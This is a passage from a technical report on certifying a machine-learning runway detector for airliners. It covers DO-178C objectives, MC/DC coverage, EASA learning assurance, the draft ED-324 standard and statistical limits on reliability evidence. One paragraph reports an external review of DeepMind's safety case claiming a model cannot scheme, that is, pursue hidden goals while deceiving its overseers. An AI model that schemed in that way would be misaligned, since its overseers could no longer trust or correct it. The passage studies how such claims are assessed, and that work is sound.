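P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose the maker argues that its detector meets the limit of one catastrophe in a billion landings in fog. The assessor is 99% confident in the argument, and the true rate would be one in 100,000 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. The assessor would have to be about 99.99% confident for that doubt to contribute no more than the permitted risk, and it is hard to see how anybody could tell 99% from 99.99% in an argument with hundreds of steps.

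### How well reviewers find flaws

The notations and formulas cannot replace the reviewer's judgement, so the quality of that judgement matters. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that reviewers may have to search a mass of documents for the argument, and that the people who write the argument often assume reviewers share their knowledge of the system. A direct test would be to plant known flaws in a set of arguments and count how many the reviewers find. There are few controlled studies of any kind, and most of the evidence is indirect.

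Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski, the developers of one of the twelve techniques. Thirty-one master's students, in three groups, rated the strength of individual argument steps on a five-point scale, some of them twice. The students' repeat ratings differed from their first by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of step (these are root-mean-square figures, which give large differences extra weight). A whole point is a large inconsistency on a five-point scale, but the participants were students and the sample arguments were few. Because nobody knew the right answers, the study measured consistency and not the ability to find flaws.

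Evidence from experts is weaker. Graydon and Holloway also report a survey of 21 safety specialists who watched a presentation of another technique. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral. Nobody checked these opinions against the technique's actual performance.

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, two of the researchers, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, independently searched three industrial safety cases for faulty reasoning. They found fallacies often enough to call their frequency significant. Earlier readers had evidently missed these fallacies or let them stand. The study could not count any flaws that both of its readers missed.

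AI developers have begun to write safety cases too, and outsiders find similar problems in them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals while deceiving the people in charge of it. Two reviewers each examined every element of one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work. The review found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing warrants and unresolved defeaters.

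## Evidence from the development process

For ordinary airborne software, a regulator mostly sees records of how people developed it. The applicant submits plans, requirements, review notes, test procedures and results. The regulator judges the program largely by the care that went into it, although a careful team can still write a bad program.

### Why regulators came to accept it

Airliner cockpits began to use large amounts of software around 1980. The Boeing 757 and 767, which the FAA certified in 1982, showed pilots much of their flight information on computer-driven screens. Regulators could not ask for a failure rate for software, and no test programme could run long enough to demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

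RTCA, a US association of companies and government agencies that writes aviation standards, published the first edition of DO-178 in 1982. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the equivalent standard as ED-12. The standard is based on the idea that people introduce software errors at identifiable steps: an engineer leaves out a requirement, a designer misreads one, a programmer reverses a comparison. Most of these mistakes leave a mismatch between two documents, or between a document and the code, that someone comparing the two has a fair chance of noticing. If developers make all the comparisons and correct what they find, few errors should remain.

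The first edition was closer to a statement of good practice than to a checklist, and applicants had to work out with regulators what satisfied it. A 1985 revision, DO-178A, said more about engineering method. DO-178B gave the standard its present form in 1992, with tables of objectives that grow longer at the stricter levels. DO-178C followed in December 2011 and kept most of this, but came with supplements on newer techniques such as mathematical proof. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from aerospace companies, describe it as the classic example of a standard written by an international committee and accepted by both American and European regulators. Change is slow, and EUROCAE, in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), expects revisions of three supporting documents in 2029 and 2030.

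### What each level requires

An objective in DO-178C states a result, such as accurate and consistent requirements, and the developer chooses how to achieve it. The DAL determines how many objectives apply.

| DAL | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | 69 | Every decision comes out both true and false |
| C | 62 | Every statement runs |
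| D | 26 | No requirement |
| E | 0 | No requirement |

DAL A differs from DAL B by only two objectives, the stricter coverage measure and a check on any machine code that the compiler adds without a counterpart in the source. The step from D to C is much bigger. At DAL D, developers check the finished program against its high-level requirements and can largely ignore its internal structure, but from DAL C upward they must also verify the detailed design and the code. Partly because of this gap, EUROCAE has set up a working group on lower-risk applications. The group complains that software often ends up at DAL C when something between C and D would match the risk better, and that drone makers and other newcomers struggle to turn the standard's abstract objectives into engineering tasks.

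Higher levels also require more independence. For some objectives, the person who checks a piece of work must be someone other than its author, though it may be a colleague. Rushby counts 33 such objectives at DAL A, and the number drops to about twenty at DAL B and a handful at DAL C. The rule exists because authors tend to repeat their own misreadings. Suppose the software must reject any position more than 100 metres from the runway. The requirement means 100 metres from the edge, but the programmer measures from the centre line. If the same programmer writes the test, it will measure from the centre line too, and the program will pass. An independent tester may catch the mistake, unless the requirement is ambiguous enough to mislead both of them.

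### Traceability and structural coverage

The conventional software around the runway detector's network illustrates traceability. One system requirement is that the autopilot must not follow an unconfirmed runway position. An engineer derives from this a high-level software requirement that the position be released only if the network's score is high enough and either the satellite position agrees or the pilot has confirmed the runway. Low-level requirements then define "high enough" and "agrees" precisely enough for a programmer to write the code. At each step the developers record which item came from which, and they link the tests to the requirements in the same way.

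A reviewer can follow the links from requirements down to code to find requirements that nobody implemented, and from code back up to find code that traces to no requirement. Such code may be a leftover, or it may meet a real need that nobody wrote down, but either way somebody has to explain it.

Structural coverage is a second way of finding unexplained code. Developers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the program the tests exercised. If some part never ran, the developers missed a test, the requirements have a gap, or the code should not be there. Writing extra tests just to make the missing lines run would raise the coverage score without explaining why the original tests missed them.

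Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the measure for DAL A. The tests must make each decision and each condition both true and false, and must show that changing any one condition alone can change the outcome. Four tests are enough for the detector's rule, A and (B or C), which has three conditions.

| Test | A: network's score is high | B: satellite position agrees | C: pilot has confirmed | Release the position? |
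|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy the DAL B measure, since the decision is true in one and false in the other. But if a programmer forgot the satellite and the pilot and wrote only "A", the code would pass both of those tests and fail test 3.

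Trying every combination of three conditions would take eight tests. MC/DC usually needs one more test than there are conditions, so a decision with ten conditions needs about 11 tests instead of 1,024. Running fewer tests can leave errors undetected. If the programmer had written "exactly one of B and C" where the requirement meant "at least one", all four tests would still pass, but the software would withhold the position when the satellite and the pilot both agree. A tester working from the requirement would probably try that case, but MC/DC can be satisfied without it.

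### Whether the process predicts safety

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for statistical certification of AI, repeats the common claim that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. If true, the record is impressive, because it covers four decades and a very large number of flights.

The safety record of airliner software is weaker evidence for the development process than it looks. It counts only crashes in which software failed to do what its developers intended. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight control software pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading, as its requirements specified, so both crashes can be left out. The record is also for whole aircraft, with backup systems, pilots who can take over, and avionics from companies that have built them for generations.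 Above all, the record has no comparison group, because nearly all airliner software since the 1990s has gone through some edition of DO-178 and no similar fleet has flown without it.

A more direct test would be to compare the levels with one another. If the process works as its designers suppose, DAL A software should contain fewer errors than DAL B software. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), by Andy German of the British defence technology company QinetiQ, describes one such comparison. Analysts searched airborne code for anomalies after its developers had finished with it, and found no discernible difference between the two levels. The levels differ by only a few objectives and most anomalies in code are harmless, so this is limited evidence against the process, but it is one of the few measurements anyone has made.

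The link between process and safety is more assumed than measured. The assumption is reasonable, because each objective targets a mistake that programmers do make, and reviews and tests find such mistakes. But nobody has established how much each of the 71 objectives contributes to safety, or how much of the safety is due to cautious design and experienced staff. This matters little while the technology stays the same and developers keep meeting every objective. When a new technology makes some objectives impossible to meet, nobody has data on how much safety is lost or how much a substitute restores.

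### What breaks for a neural network

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in aviation, with members from industry, universities and the regulators. In April 2021 it published its first major product, a statement of concerns (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). The committee reviewed the existing standards for systems, software and hardware to see whether a typical machine-learning project could comply with them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. Those methods remain necessary because a network still runs as software on a computer.

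The first break is in the chain of requirements. The maker can require the network to place the runway within ten metres, but the next layer down would need a requirement for each weight, and no engineer can write one stating why, for example, weight number 4,017 should be 0.31. In the FAA's analysis, designers validate each layer of requirements by explaining how it covers the layer above, and learning breaks this link because the lowest layer of requirements is the trained network itself. Engineers can trace the code that runs the network only as far as a description of the network. The FAA sees the same difficulty with failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and work out the consequences of each, because they may not be able to identify the ways a learned system can fail.

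A neural network's weights are harder to explain than other numbers in software that have no obvious requirement behind them, such as the coefficients of a filter that smooths a noisy altitude signal. DO-178C lets developers treat such numbers as data and verify them along with the code, and a maker might argue that weights should be treated the same way. But an engineer derives a filter's coefficients from an equation, so a colleague can repeat the derivation and say what would happen if one coefficient doubled. Repeating the training of a network usually produces a different set of weights, and engineers cannot explain the values in either set from the training.

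Coverage breaks in a different way, since developers can still measure it and the score will be excellent. A typical artificial neuron computes

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are its inputs, the w's are its weights and b is a constant. The program that runs the network consists mostly of loops that repeat this calculation, so a single image sends the computer through nearly every line. Taking the larger of zero and the sum is a decision of a sort, but thousands of neurons pass through it for each image, some with positive sums and some with negative ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one test case can yield 100% coverage. A network that marked every motorway as a runway would score as well as a perfect one. Counting active neurons instead of lines would not restore the check either, because no requirement states what any particular neuron is for, and so a neuron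 that stays silent during the tests is not evidence of a missing requirement.

The training data is a kind of specification because it defines how the network should behave. Each labelled image is in effect one small requirement that the network locate the runway's corners at the labelled positions. A set of 50,000 images contains 50,000 such requirements but no explicit ones for the cases in between, where the training procedure determines the network's behaviour.

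A specification of this sort can contain errors that reviewers would notice in written requirements but may miss in images. Some runways have a displaced threshold, meaning that aircraft must not touch down on the first few hundred metres of pavement, perhaps because of a hill on the approach. If the people who label the images mark the start of the pavement instead of the displaced threshold, the network learns to guide aircraft to a place where they must not land. A pilot would object at once to a written rule that said this, but here the error exists only as misplaced corners in a few hundred images, and the network's agreement with them would count as good performance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) made the general point to a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process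 that produced it.

The way developers build models also fits badly with DO-178C. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) contrasts their iterative process with the standard's document-centred stages, in which a team finishes and reviews one stage before relying on it in the next. Ordinary programmers iterate too, but when they change one module, they can analyse which others it affects and repeat only the affected checks. Retraining the detector to cope better with wet runways may change every weight, and with them its behaviour on dry runways, so the evidence from the previous version no longer applies.

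### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA proposed to shift scrutiny to the data and learning process that produce the system's behaviour, an approach it called learning assurance. In an early paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency wanted assurance to focus on whether the data are correct, complete and representative, and on the learning and its verification. Its series of concept papers sets out the details and guides early applicants until there are binding rules. The second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August 2026, adds more highly automated systems and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

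The definition of learning assurance is modelled on that of development assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the 2024 paper, which defines it as the same planned and systematic work to find and correct errors, applied to a data-driven learning process. EASA adds that the model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, must generalise, and must be robust. This addition is in tension with the first part of the definition, which describes what programmers do to remove errors, because setting a level of performance means accepting that some errors will remain.

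Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests of ever larger assemblies. Each test checks the requirement opposite it. The W-shaped process adds a second V for the learning. The SAE and EUROCAE committee adopted the same shape for its draft standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). In the draft, the first V runs from the model's requirements through data and training to a model verified on the developers' own computers. In the second, developers implement that model in the aircraft's hardware and software and verify it there.

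#### Requirements and the boundary of the learned part

The process starts by defining a machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For the detector, this includes the step that crops and shrinks the camera image before it reaches the network. The definition addresses the risk of a gap between two teams' checks. If the learning team tests the network only on well-cropped images and the software team checks only that the cropping code meets its requirements, neither team will discover that the crop cuts off the runway in a crosswind, when the nose points away from it.

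The maker must also define the operational design domain for the constituent. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats this definition as central to learning assurance, because nobody can judge whether the training data are good enough without it. The maker can list ranges for the sun's height, the visibility, the runway surface and the camera's angle, and a reviewer can check whether the data span them. However, if nobody thought to list a condition, such as the large crosses that airports paint on closed runways, no later check against the domain will reveal the omission.

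#### Data

Under EASA's guidance, the applicant must define quality requirements for the data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, and then verify that the data meets them. The draft standard also covers how developers collect data, prepare it and divide it into training, validation and test sets.

Suppose the detector's maker combines its forty airports with four seasons, three kinds of light and a dry or wet surface. A count might show that 130 of the 960 combinations have no images. Counting rules out the possibility that the developers overlooked a condition they already knew to be important. Having a second person independently label a sample of images addresses careless labelling, much as independent review does for code. It would not catch the displaced thresholds if both labellers followed the same mistaken instruction, so a pilot needs to review the labelling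 instructions, which are the closest thing the project has to a conventional requirements document.

One image for each of the 960 combinations would cover them all but prove very little. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for concrete means of compliance with the learning-assurance objectives. According to EASA, the consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project's main subjects included data completeness and representativeness, which suggests that EASA wrote these objectives before applicants had an agreed way of meeting them.

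#### Model design and training

The developers must document how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data through every training run, and identify the hardware and software on which they trained it. If they want to argue that the training environment reliably produces safe models, they must qualify it as they would a tool. EASA prefers that developers rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model that will fly.

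These records identify the model the maker is describing and show where it came from. If the detector misbehaves at one airport, engineers can find the images from that airport, see who labelled them, and check whether they were used in training. EASA's guidance calls this traceability, but traceability in DO-178C also lets a programmer trace a line of code to the reason for having it. The detector's developers can trace a weight only to the training run that set it, which doesn't explain the weight's purpose.

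EASA tries to recover some of the lost insight through "development explainability", which gives engineers and auditors information on how the model arrives at its results. One technique is a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If the heatmaps for one airport highlighted the access road beside the runway, the developers would know that the network's correct outputs depended on the road and might become wrong when the road was closed. Tests at the same airport would not have revealed this problem. But each heatmap covers only one image, and even many reassuring heatmaps do not establish a rule that the network follows. EASA expects applicants to take additional safety measures where they cannot get full insight.

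#### Verification of the trained model

The next doubt is whether the network has learned to find runways or has memorised the ones in its training set. The maker has to choose performance measures in advance and apply them to independent data that reflect the conditions of service. One of EASA's objectives also calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. Such a bound is a mathematical guarantee, usually at a stated confidence, that the model's error on new data will exceed its error on known data by no more than a certain margin. The guarantee holds only if the new data come from the same conditions as the old, and for large networks the provable margins are often too wide to be useful. MLEAP also looked for practical ways to meet this objective.

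Robustness objectives address sensitivity to small disturbances. The developers add noise, glare or lens smears to the images and check that the reported position barely changes. This removes the doubt about the disturbances they test.

For ordinary software, traceability and coverage help engineers find functions that no requirement calls for. None of the objectives for a learned model does this. Performance tests measure how often the detector is wrong on the approaches the maker recorded. If an unusual pattern of shadows makes it report a runway in a ploughed field, but no test image contains that pattern, the records will look the same as those for a network without the fault.

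#### Implementation

Developers train a network on powerful computers, using number formats and software that are unsuitable for an aircraft. Before the network can fly, they may round its weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers and compile it for a small processor. These changes can alter its output. Suppose the network receives an image 512 pixels wide that spans 60 degrees. At a distance of one kilometre, each pixel covers more than two metres. If rounding moves the detected edge of the runway by five pixels, the error uses up the whole ten-metre tolerance.

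EASA requires the applicant to document each transformation of the trained model and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. The draft standard has a similar requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that developers have to check this by comparing the complete implemented model with the trained one, not by checking separate pieces of software or hardware. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a processor for running neural networks, also names verifiable preservation of a model's meaning as a condition for certifying such hardware.

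These objectives remove the doubt they address more completely than any of the other new ones. The right output is whatever the trained model produced, and engineers can compare the aircraft's computer with the model on as many images as they like. The old standards also apply again from this point. The description of the trained model serves as the requirement, and developers can trace the code and the stored weights to it under DO-178C, or under DO-254 for custom hardware. They can show with great rigour that the aircraft carries the network they verified, but this does not correct the network's mistakes.

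### The limit at DAL C and the FAA's objection

The committee acknowledges the gaps by limiting the standard's use. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, the first issue covers only AI trained on labelled examples, and only up to DAL C. An applicant cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for DAL A or B. The presentation describes this as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. EASA, too, will at first accept only applications whose learned parts need no more than DAL C. It will not lower the level merely because the learned part is a small piece of a larger system.

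This limit rules out using the detector to land in fog, which needs DAL A. The daylight version, with a pilot watching the runway, has a major failure condition and needs DAL C, so it would just qualify. Under DO-178C, developers of conventional software at DAL C must meet 62 objectives, including a trace from requirements to code. The new standard would allow learned systems at that level without an equivalent trace, based on objectives that have no service record yet.

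The presentation also shows that the committee has not quite decided what it means for a model to be correct. One slide defines a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", with allowance for open problem reports. The same slide describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance at thresholds and accepting errors. Both can be true if "correct" means that the error rate is below its threshold. But a detector that is correct in this sense still misplaces some runways, so the safety assessment has to account for those errors. For conventional software, the development process could deal with errors instead.

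The FAA has a more basic reservation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned about the draft's emphasis on the development process over evaluation of the finished model. It has described six characteristics on which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence:

- precision, or how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data
- behaviour, both inside the operational design domain and outside it
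- the expected error when the model is in use
- the statistical level of confidence in its output
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs.

The old objection to process evidence, that its link to safety is unmeasured, has more force for learning assurance. Regulators could accept an unmeasured link for DO-178 because forty years of flying gave them some reason to, but learning assurance has no such history. A network, unlike a large conventional program, can also easily be run on a million images, so it seems perverse to examine its training records more closely than the network itself.

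Yet assessing the FAA's characteristics also requires evidence from the process. Precision measures agreement with the labels, so the detector that aims for the wrong end of a displaced threshold would score very well. The expected error depends on whether the test images resemble those in service, and completeness is a property of the data, so nobody can judge it by examining the model. To trust these measurements, an evaluator has to know how people gathered, labelled and separated the data, which the data stage of the W covers. The case for examining the process is therefore strong for the data but weak for the training runs, because measuring the finished model can usually replace the training record.

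### The status of ARP6983/ED-324 at the end of 2026

The standard was still a draft in autumn 2026. Progress has been slow because the committee works by consensus and has received many comments. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited the wider industry to comment from 1 August to mid-September. That August, the committee told the FAA meeting that it planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's annual report gave a later target of the third quarter of 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, then listed ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

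The December date probably means "by the end of the year". The same list gives 31 December 2024 for the committee's taxonomy of AI terms, which the committee says it published on 12 December, so EUROCAE seems to round such dates to the end of a period. EUROCAE expects the companion documents later, in the middle of 2027. They include a volume of supporting information and a report on use cases, which would show applicants how to apply the standard to real products. The committee had planned the report for the second quarter of 2026. A second issue of the standard is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

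After the standard is published, regulators must still accept it before it can serve as a means of compliance. The FAA recognised DO-178C in July 2013, about nineteen months after its publication, even though it was a revision of a standard the agency already used. EASA has cited the ED-324 draft in a regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to comments on the proposal. EASA has also set conditions for recognising the standard, including that it keep covering air traffic systems as well as aircraft and reflect practice across a wide range of industry. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still recommended developing new AI-specific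 standards and certification processes.

A maker that applied for approval of the daylight detector in late 2026 could follow the draft, but would have to persuade the regulator that this was enough for its own project. The committee has not yet agreed on even initial guidance for the version that lands in fog.

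## Evidence from testing and flight hours

Since there is no agreed development process for the version of the runway detector used to land in fog, its maker might ask the regulator to judge the finished product by its record. The maker would fly the detector, count the landings on which it went wrong, and apply for approval once the record was long enough. This approach can be applied to both learned and hand-written software, because the tester doesn't need to know how the product works inside, but the length of the record required is a problem.

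### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt).

To claim that the true rate is below λ, the tester needs a test that a worse system would probably fail. By the usual convention of 95% confidence, a system with a rate of λ or more may have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting e^(−λt) to 0.05 gives

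t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

| Claimed limit on failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running day and night | Time for 1,000 airliners flying 3,300 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 month |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 9 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 900 years |

These figures assume a perfect record. A single failure raises the requirement from about 3/λ to 4.7/λ, and a second raises it to 6.3/λ.

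The last row, for catastrophic failure conditions, requires about thirty times the hours such a fleet would fly in 30 years. For the detector in fog, the limit applies per landing, so the maker would need three billion landings without a dangerous error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) puts the world's commercial flights at roughly forty million a year, so this would take 75 years even if every flight landed in fog using the detector.

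The daylight version's limit for an unannounced sideways error of more than ten metres was one in 100,000 landings, which takes 300,000 landings without such an error to support. The 4,000 recorded approaches in the maker's safety argument would support a limit of about one in 1,300 if none of them had such an error. If the network confused a taxiway with the runway on one of those approaches, they support a limit of only about one in 840.

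### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Two papers published in 1993 argued that better test methods would not close this gap. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. With one unit on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units, it is still 114 years, and they noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten units of such expensive systems.

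Developers who fix each error they find can plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the requirement in their example is a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted line reached that level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

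Testing faster than real time helps when a system receives few inputs. A system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need only 1.3 years. Flight controls take in at least ten inputs a second, so Butler and Finelli expected faster testing to help them little. Modern computers weaken this part of their argument when the system is a neural network. If the detector processes ten images a second for three minutes of each landing, three billion landings produce 5.4 trillion images, which a data centre handling a million images a second would process in about two months. The maker would still lack recordings of three billion different landings, and replaying the same few thousand would add no new evidence.

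Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and the aircraft follows the majority. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But a test long enough to measure each version's failure rate is far too short to confirm independence. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence would put joint failures at around one every ten billion hours. If the true rate were one every ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than independence predicts.

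The other paper was by two specialists in software reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. The 95% in the calculation above only describes how often a bad system would pass the test. To say how probable it is that this system is good, an assessor needs Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an assessor who starts with a particular form of ignorance, treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the probability of surviving a further t hours after t₀ clean hours is

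t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99% chance of running another ten hours without failure, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. An assessor must observe a billion failure-free hours before giving the system a 50% chance of running another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this state of ignorance is unrealistic, so they worked out how much prior belief would make up for a short test. Their example was a system required to have a 50% chance of lasting a million hours, tested for only 1,000. In one solution, the assessor had to put the chance at 46% before the test, and the 1,000 hours raised that estimate only to 50%.

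Littlewood and Strigini showed that developers' past successes are also a weak basis for such belief. If a development method has produced n products and all met their targets, an assessor who started with no prior knowledge of the method's success rate should give the next product a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target. After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. DO-178 has a longer record, but that record has the weaknesses described earlier, and no comparable record exists for learned systems.

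Both papers show that nobody could know from testing that software is that reliable until the product had flown a great deal, though neither shows that software cannot be that reliable. The same view already appears in DO-178A, in a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote. The standard sets no numerical requirements for software errors because available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini object that it still calls for a very low failure probability and accepts evidence that cannot establish it. They would rather design systems so that no program has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance of the period, for example, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

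### Combining test hours with prior confidence

An assessor usually knows something before testing starts. The objection to using that knowledge in a Bayesian analysis is that the method requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and no one knows enough to specify one. When the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the distribution that the assessor chose for convenience.

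Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what he or she can defend, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below the engineering goal ε". Many distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion and uses that. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a required limit p is at least

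θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ is the prior confidence that the system meets the goal, and ε is smaller than p. In this worst case, a good system only just meets its goal, and a bad one is only just worse than the limit, which makes it as hard as possible to tell them apart. Solving for n gives, to a close approximation,

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε),

where c is the confidence the assessor wants to reach.

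Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles, and developers aimed to make the cars a hundred times safer. To show with 95% confidence that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the developers had met their goal, and 476 million with only 10%.

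The same formula gives the following figures for the detector if the maker aims for an error rate of one hundredth of the limit in each case.

| Use | Limit per landing | Clean landings, classical calculation | With 90% prior confidence | With 10% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, with a pilot watching | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 75,000 | 520,000 |
| Fog | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 755 million | 5.2 billion |

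A hundred airliners each making 1,500 landings a year would complete 75,000 in six months. Prior confidence therefore shortens the daylight trial from two years to a manageable six months, but it only reduces the fog trial from 75 years of the world's flights to 19, which is still impractical. Zhao and colleagues agree that some targets will remain too high to verify.

The table's results depend on the prior of 90%, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no landings. Someone therefore has to justify the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of safety faults. They also suggest basing the confidence on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning. Neural networks have no long record of guiding airliners to runways, so the detector's maker would have to rely on the subsystems,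 mainly the conventional program that compares the network's answer with the satellite position. That would be reasonable if the comparison catches the network's mistakes, but most of the confidence would then be in the subsystems rather than the network.

The conservative method also requires more evidence than the classical one when failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, the classical calculation required about five billion miles to support a claim of slightly better safety than human drivers, while the conservative one required 79 billion.

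Its results for modified systems apply to retrained networks. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse, A's miles count in full for B. At 99% certainty, B needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% it needs 170 million, more than A needed, because the assessor's strong prior confidence was in A's design and extends to B only through the weaker belief that B is no worse. The same calculation applies when the car moves to a new city or the detector to a forty-first airport.

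An assessor can also misuse the method by taking the least favourable distribution for one question and reusing it for another. It may be favourable for the second question, and Zhao and colleagues show that reusing it produces unjustified optimism. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) therefore derives separate worst cases for the probability of future operation without failure, which Littlewood and Strigini had calculated from a single prior.

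The record must also show what kind of error occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies logs that show when a car's safety monitor was wrong but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. It finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the runway detector, a log that counted both missed and misplaced runways as "wrong" would not show how many of the errors were the dangerous kind.

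### From errors per image to failures per landing

Developers of neural networks usually report accuracy per image. Suppose the detector is right on 99.9% of images and processes ten a second. A three-minute approach contains 1,800 images, so on average 1.8 of them are wrong. An hour of operation would produce 36 wrong images. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one during an approach would be

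1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 83%.

If every wrong image counted as a failure, a limit of one failure per 100,000 landings would allow only about six wrong images in a billion.

But the network's errors cause the landing system to fail only if they last long enough to steer the aircraft off course. An airliner cannot move forty metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so a simple filter can discard a single image in which the runway appears to have shifted that far. If errors were independent, the chance that any ten given images in a row were all wrong would be 10⁻³⁰, and the filter would prevent almost all such failures.

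The errors could also occur together. For example, the network could be flawless on 99 approaches and then follow a wet taxiway for eighteen seconds on the hundredth. That is 180 wrong images out of 180,000, so the accuracy is again 99.9%, but the aircraft is in danger on one landing in a hundred. Successive images show nearly the same scene, so real errors are probably closer to this pattern than to the independent one. The maker can't determine how close from the accuracy figure alone and has to record how long each run of errors lasts.

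Clustering also reduces how much a test set can prove. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent observations as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

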